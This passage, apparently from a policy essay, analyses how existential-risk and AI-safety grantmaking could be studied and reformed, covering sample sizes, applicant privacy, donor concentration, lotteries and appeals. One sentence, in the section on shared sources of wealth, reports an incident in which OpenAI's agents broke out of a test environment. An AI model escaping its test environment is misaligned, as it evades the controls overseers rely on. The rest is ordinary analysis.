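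Files can also be misleading, because a careful grantmaker may give her real reasons only by phone. Funders may choose which files to release, and the tobacco companies released theirs only when courts forced them to. Historians know a lot about Warren Weaver's decisions because the Rockefeller Foundation kept its officers' diaries and later opened its archive. A funder today could promise to open its files after twenty years, when few careers would still be at risk.

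### How many people would a study need?

Suppose 40 per cent of people without a grant stay in the field and researchers want to know whether a grant raises this to 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they need about 95 people in each group. The standard formula for two percentages, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, is:

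people per group = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Halving the difference to be detected makes the required study about four times as large, because the formula squares the difference. Detecting a rise from 45 to 55 per cent takes about 390 people per group, and detecting a rise of three points would take more than 4,000. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) recommends doing this calculation before an experiment begins, to check whether it has a reasonable chance of success. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) warns that calculating a study's power afterwards from the effect it found is often unreliable.

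BlueDot has made many grants that could be studied, but most were small. By Manifund's count, it had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, of which 1,181 were Rapid Grants averaging about $3,000. Earlier Rapid Grants were smaller. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 that averaged about $650, mostly for people who had taken or taught BlueDot's own courses. Most of that money paid for computing, and $650 of computing time would probably not raise anyone's chance of staying in the field by 20 percentage points.

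The other 95 were career transition grants, which could plausibly change a career. (Later that month BlueDot listed only 84, plus 11 media grants, so it had probably moved some to a new category.) Ninety-five recipients are just enough to detect a 20-point effect, but only if BlueDot also rejected 95 similarly strong applicants. The programme began in May 2026, so nobody will know until about 2029 who stayed for three years.

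Other rounds are smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications and funded 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Astral Codex Ten, whose grants cover many subjects, funded 42 of 654 applications, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). The Long-Term Future Fund's report for late 2021 lists 34 grantees and an acceptance rate of 54 per cent, excluding hopeless applications, which implies that the fund rejected about 29 serious applicants.

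| Grant round | Funded | Closest unfunded group | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot career grants, to 1 November 2026 | 95 | Not published | 20 points, with 95 similar rejected applicants |
| Alignment Project, first round | 60 | 41 shortlisted | 28 points |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 33 | 58 endorsed by reviewers | 31 points |
| Long-Term Future Fund, late 2021 | 34 | About 29 | 35 points |
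| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | 42 | 612 others | 22 points |

These figures assume that about half of each group stays in the field. They also make the rounds look more useful for comparison than they are, because they treat funded and unfunded people as equally good. That assumption is least believable for Astral Codex Ten, where the unfunded group includes every weak application. At grantmaking.ai, 33 of 581 applications received awards, but most of the other 548 applicants are a poor comparison for the same reason. Several Alignment Project winners are professors at famous universities, who will have careers with or without the grant.

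Combining applicants from the Alignment Project, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund's round would give a sample of 127 funded and 128 unfunded people, enough to detect an effect of about 18 percentage points. That is close to the 16-point gap in later grants that the Dutch study found, but far above the two or three points found at other public funders.

A funding-line study needs many more people than the formula suggests, because only applicants near the line are informative. In the study of six public funders described earlier, only 1,699 of 40,369 early-career applicants were close enough to use. Stommes, Aronow and Sævje (2021) write that this design can need a sample "orders of magnitude larger" than an experiment. Their paper, *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*, examined 45 studies in political science and found that most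 could have detected only large effects. About three times as many results fell just above the usual threshold for significance as just below it, which suggests that results that weren't significant often went unpublished. A small study of existential risk funding could easily report a large effect that was due to chance.

Drawing lots among applicants of similar quality would avoid this problem, and 95 people per group would then be enough for a 20-point effect.

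The best existing sample is probably in the Long-Term Future Fund's files. Manifund says the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, and many are old enough to show effects on careers. If a quarter of the grants could be matched with rejected applications of similar quality, a study could detect an effect of about 14 percentage points. Some people received several grants, so the sample would be somewhat smaller.

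### Who would share the files, and who could pay?

Rejected applicants did not agree to have their careers studied, and people in a small field are easy to identify. If a study of 600 applicants reports its results by five subjects, four regions, two sexes and three career stages, there are 120 combinations, with an average of five people in each. A reader who knows the field could work out who the female biosecurity researcher from East Africa was, and would then know that a funder had rejected her.

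Other fields have found ways to limit this risk. RoRI, the institute behind the study of six public funders, has a platform where funders can share application data confidentially. The US Census Bureau checked Tham and colleagues' results before publication to make sure they did not reveal anyone's private information. Funders of existential risk research could use a similar arrangement and publish only figures for large groups.

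New application forms could ask people for permission to follow their careers whether or not they get funding. Grantmakers should not see the answer until they have decided, or applicants may feel they have to agree. For older applications, the funder could write to people on the researchers' behalf. Those who had a bad experience may be more eager than others to reply, or more reluctant to hear from the funder again, so the researchers should report how many people did not reply.

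The funders that agree to take part may also be those with the least to hide. A donor who supports several grant programmes could reduce this bias by asking all of them to join, but this would depend on the donor's goodwill. It would help if outsiders knew which funders had refused.

An experiment would add little to a large funder's costs, because the funder is going to make the grants anyway. Myers (2023) argues in *Experimentation at NIH* that experiments on science funding are rare partly because they can need thousands of participants and each grant is expensive. Few academics could afford one, but Myers thinks the NIH lacks only the initiative to run them. At BlueDot's average of about $59,500, career grants for 95 people cost $5.7 million. Tracing those 95 people and 95 rejected applicants might take ten hours each, or about $95,000 in total at $50 an hour.

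An outside body, such as a public research council or a general science foundation, could pay that smaller sum. *Early-career setback and future career impact* used the NIH's records, but its funding came from the US Air Force's research office, the National Science Foundation, Northwestern University and the Sloan Foundation. If Coefficient Giving paid for a study of existential risk research, the researchers would be studying their own funder, from which they might want another grant.

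The researchers would still need Coefficient's help, since it and the programmes it supports hold many of the files. They could protect themselves by publishing their analysis plan before seeing any data and signing an agreement that lets funders correct errors and protect applicants' privacy, but not delay or block the results.

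## Which funding arrangements might widen the range of people who advance?

Funders can change how they choose people without waiting for such studies, but a reform helps only if it addresses the stage at which the field loses people. A student in Nairobi who has never heard of the fund won't benefit from an appeals process, and wider advertising won't help a critic whom the grantmaker has already decided to reject.

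### More donors

A second donor can support people the first one turns down. Coefficient Giving has given some evidence that it and Good Ventures leave good work unfunded. In October 2025 it said it could usually point outside donors to AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the least effective ones Good Ventures was then making. It was recruiting donors at the time, so it had a reason to be optimistic.

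Grantees cannot create this variety by themselves. If one funder supplies 90 per cent of a field's money, its organisations must get 90 per cent of their combined budgets from that funder. One organisation can reduce its dependence by raising money from other donors, but unless those donors give more in total, another organisation becomes more dependent. An organisation could also reduce its dependence by shrinking, but a group that gets $900,000 from the main funder and $100,000 from others would have to cut its budget from $1 million to $200,000 to bring the main funder's share down to half.

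Growth in other funding may make it easier in 2026 to limit Coefficient to half of each organisation's budget. Manifund estimates that funders other than Coefficient gave $157 million to AI safety in 2025. Under that limit, their money could have supported budgets of $314 million, or 55 per cent of the year's total. Manifund estimates that the same funders may give $852 million in 2026, enough to support 92 per cent of a much larger total under the same limit.

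That figure assumes the other donors' money can go wherever a grantee needs it. But $250 million of it is expected to come from the OpenAI Foundation, which has no application route for AI safety work. Without that money, the figure is 75 per cent. So most organisations could now avoid depending on Coefficient for more than half their budgets, but only if the other funders wanted to support them.

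### When several funds give the same answer

Suppose an unusual applicant has a 20 per cent chance of impressing any one grantmaker. If she applies to five funds that judge her independently, she has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one grant (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). If all five follow the same adviser, her chance is still 20 per cent.

AI safety funders fall between these extremes. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and Caleb Parikh advises it, and both are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Coefficient draws up lists of recommended grants for other donors, and in October 2026 it appointed a managing director to expand this service. A donor who follows Coefficient's advice may fund things Good Ventures avoids, but does not judge the applicants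 independently.

Different donors can also depend on the same source of wealth. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes how Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. Much of the next wave of funding for this kind of work will come from shares in AI companies. TNW argues that if those shares fell sharply, the budget for scrutinising AI would shrink just as the need for scrutiny grew. Even ten new foundations would offer little protection against that if their money also came from Anthropic and OpenAI shares.

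### Keeping AI companies' money at a distance

Coefficient Giving has a policy of giving away its shares in AI and biosecurity companies, by default to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund reports that, according to the foundation, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The policy still leaves Coefficient with a tie to the companies, because it also supports malaria prevention and may not want the foundation's shares to lose value. Coefficient also restricts its staff's personal trading in individual shares and discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

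The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. If every funder adopted this rule, the field would give up what may become its largest source of money. The rule is more useful if a few funders adopt it, so that a researcher who finds something embarrassing about Anthropic can apply to a funder that takes no money from the company or its employees.

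These policies mainly protect people who already have funding. Astralis does not take unsolicited requests, so people it doesn't know may find it no easier to approach than a fund whose money comes largely from AI.

### Giving evaluators their own budgets

A single fund can offer several independent judgements if each evaluator controls some of the money, as in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process. Some public and private funders have tried or proposed a simpler version called a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer approve a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used it since 2017.

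*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) compared ways of choosing among 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. One method picked papers that a single reviewer had rated unusually highly compared with the other reviewers. Another picked the papers with the best average scores. When each method picked a number equal to 10 per cent of the papers accepted that year, the papers with the best averages later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than those with one strong supporter, which did about as well as papers drawn at random.

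This is evidence that one enthusiastic reviewer is unlikely to spot exceptional work that others have missed. It doesn't show whether golden tickets help newcomers, because Wang measured citations and not who the authors were. The reviewers also weren't spending golden tickets, and might have judged more carefully if they had been. Wang cites research on ARPA-E, a US energy research agency whose programme directors make the final funding decisions. The directors tended to fund proposals that had divided reviewers, and short-term performance was not significantly worse. Separate budgets may therefore be worthwhile for the variety they bring, even if they don't raise the average quality of the work.

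Giving evaluators separate budgets is riskier when a project could do harm. Suppose each of twelve evaluators has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous biology project for an excellent one. If they judge independently and any one of them can fund it, the chance that someone does is 46 per cent. A majority vote would almost always stop it. A fund could keep separate budgets but let the other evaluators block a project they think is dangerous, though not one they think is merely weak. They would have to explain the danger, since otherwise they could use the veto to exclude people they disliked.

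### Open applications and hidden names

Open applications let in people whom no grantmaker has met, but somebody has to read them. At two hours each, the 581 applications to grantmaking.ai would take one person about seven months. The Transformative AI Fund has one full-time employee, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one. Coefficient has the equivalent of about 75 people working on AI safety, by Manifund's estimate, but it expects to give away $1 billion. Reviewing a stranger's $40,000 proposal takes time that staff could spend on a $20 million one.

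Applying for funding also takes up applicants' time. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin, 2018) cites an estimate that Australian medical researchers spent 550 working years on proposals for a single round in 2012, and 79 per cent of those proposals failed. Spending longer on a proposal did not noticeably improve its chances. A fund can save time for itself and its applicants by asking for a page at first and requesting details only from the applicants it might support.

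A fund could also hide applicants' names, employers and referees at that first stage. This should help people who have good ideas but no contacts. It would help less if their ideas are unfamiliar, since reviewers tend to mark down work far from their own expertise, according to research Wang cites. Masking also hides useful information about whether applicants finish their projects, so grantmakers would need to see their records before making a final decision. In a field this small, grantmakers may recognise the author of a proposal anyway. Nobody seems to have published a trial of masked review in existential risk research, but a fund could run one cheaply by masking half its applications at random.

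### Drawing lots among good proposals

Shahar Avin, one of the main advocates of funding lotteries, worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Avin starts from the inconsistency of reviewers. A study of 2,705 Australian proposals used the reviewers' own scores to simulate what other panels might have decided. About 9 per cent of the proposals always won funding and 61 per cent never did. The other 29 per cent won or lost depending on which scores the simulation drew. Avin argues that peer review is already close to a lottery for this middle group, but a slow and expensive one that looks like a judgement of merit.

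Avin would therefore fund the clearly excellent proposals, reject the clearly poor ones and draw lots among the rest. The draw would include proposals whose merit the panel could not judge, and unorthodox ideas are likely to be among them. In Avin's simulation in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, funding with a random element produced significantly better results than peer review when the range of possible projects was large.

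The main objection to lotteries is that an imperfect score is still better than chance. Wang's results support this, since choosing rejected papers by average score beat drawing them at random. Avin replies that scores can be biased in ways nobody has measured, and that a group chosen by lot may be more varied. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a lottery that gives every proposal above a threshold the same chance can fund a clearly weaker one ahead of a stronger one. Funding the best proposals outright, as Avin suggests, makes this less likely.

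Public funders have tried several kinds of lottery. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses one only to break ties. It tested the method on a postdoctoral scheme from 2018 to 2020 and then allowed it in all its schemes, according to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. In March 2021 the draw affected 9 of 278 proposals in mathematics, science and engineering. A draw that small can do little to change who gets funded, but it spares the panel from inventing a reason to choose between equal proposals.

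In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a lottery to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* reports a survey of 126 applicants, of whom 63 per cent accepted the lottery for these grants and 40 per cent would have accepted it for others. Applicants' own results seem to have influenced their answers. Eighteen of the 23 lottery winners approved of the lottery for Explorer Grants, compared with 21 of the 48 applicants whom the panel had rejected before the draw.

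The British Academy's grant lottery may have had its biggest effect on who applied. Since 2022, the Academy has drawn lots for small grants in the humanities and social sciences, after its fellows remove proposals below a quality threshold. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reports that applications rose by about 70 per cent. Asian and Asian British researchers' share of awards rose six points, from 11 to 17 per cent, but their share of applications also rose six points, from 13 to 19 per cent. The share of awards going to people outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or with no institution, rose only from 85 to 87 per cent.

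Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programmes. They found about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. The comparison makes it less likely that a general trend in British universities explains the increase. Emond works for the Academy, which has an interest in the trial's success.

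The lottery may also have made success rates more equal. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* gives interim figures for all non-white researchers. Their share of applications rose from 25 to 35 per cent, and their share of awards rose from 19 to 34 per cent. But if a lottery attracts 70 per cent more applications and the budget stays the same, each applicant's chance of winning falls by about two-fifths.

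Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) had less striking results. It funds its top-rated proposals and draws lots among those in the next tier. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) found no significant change in the make-up of the winners. White applicants' success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than that of other applicants. A more typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points, so some of the apparent improvement was luck. NERC points out that its lottery cannot undo bias in the ratings that decide who enters it. Even a draw among all the fundable proposals would have done little to narrow the gaps.

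Drawing lots before anyone rates the proposals would avoid that problem, but would also admit weak ones. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites research on a German scheme that did this. That research linked the early draw to a higher share of women and lower costs.

For existential risk, a lottery seems best suited to small first grants, where many applicants look equally promising and a poor choice wastes little money. If grantmaking.ai had drawn its 33 winners from the 91 applications that reviewers endorsed, each would have had a 36 per cent chance, whether or not anyone knew the applicant. The lottery would not have helped the 490 applicants without an endorsement. Endorsed applicants who lost the draw would also have formed a fair comparison group for studying careers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*,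 made this kind of comparison with 88 researchers from New Zealand's lottery, though a group that small can reveal only large effects.

### Longer posts and money for critics

A researcher with a secure job can disagree with a donor or spend three years on a difficult question. Wang thinks the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work comes from a scheme that gave scientists a long time and tolerated failure. That evidence concerns research quality, but a long-term job should also help people who cannot afford to live from one grant to the next.

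Giving one person a secure post leaves less money to give others a chance. An endowment of $3.75 million that pays out 4 per cent a year can support a $150,000 post indefinitely, but the same money would pay for about 63 career grants of the average size BlueDot has been making. If the university chooses badly, the person it appoints may hold the post for thirty years.

Government grants can also be too short to support long-term posts. AI Forge, a US government programme for university research on AI safety, offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million. To reduce researchers' dependence on donors, a university or government would have to commit to salaries that outlast a single project.

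Donors could also reserve money for people who challenge their assumptions. One per cent of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026 would pay 100 researchers $100,000 each. Deciding who counts as a critic is difficult, because a donor who chooses the critics may prefer mild ones, and applicants may exaggerate their disagreements to qualify. It would be better for the donor to hand over several years' money at once, with no right to take it back, and let an outside panel fund tests of specific assumptions, such as the claim that AI is a greater danger than nuclear war. The panel should fund good tests whichever way the results might go. There is little evidence on how well such a fund would work.

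### Reasons, appeals and protection from retaliation

If a grantmaker has deliberately excluded someone, she needs a way to find out and to challenge the decision. A lottery won't help her if the grantmaker keeps her out of the draw, and a new donor won't help if the grantmaker warns that donor about her.

Giving rejected applicants written reasons would be a modest start. The Swiss foundation tells applicants when a lottery decided their case, so those who lose know that their proposals were good. Avin suggests that panels tell rejected applicants which past projects they used to judge a proposal as poor. Writing reasons for grantmaking.ai's 548 unsuccessful applicants would have taken about 91 hours, at ten minutes each. A grantmaker can give a false reason, but a written one is easier to check. If a fund rejects a critic's proposal as too theoretical and then funds three equally theoretical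 ones, she can use the written reason to show the inconsistency.

An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the decision. To keep the work manageable, a fund could limit appeals to complaints about factual errors, undeclared conflicts of interest or applicants being penalized for their views. The usual remedy would be a fresh review rather than a grant, since a proposal that was treated unfairly may still be weak.

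Critics who already have grants need protection from losing them. A grant agreement could list the grounds on which the funder may stop paying, such as fraud or dangerous research, and state that criticising the funder is not one of them. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund had used such a list, John Wentworth and its other grantees would have known in advance what kinds of public statement could end their funding.

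Donors can reasonably object to some of this. They are giving away their own money, and may not want to support someone whose behaviour they find repugnant. If the rules become too burdensome, they can give to another cause, leaving the field with less money. As a compromise, donors might finish paying any grant they have promised, unless one of the listed grounds applies, but remain free to refuse the next one. The researcher would then have time to look for another funder.
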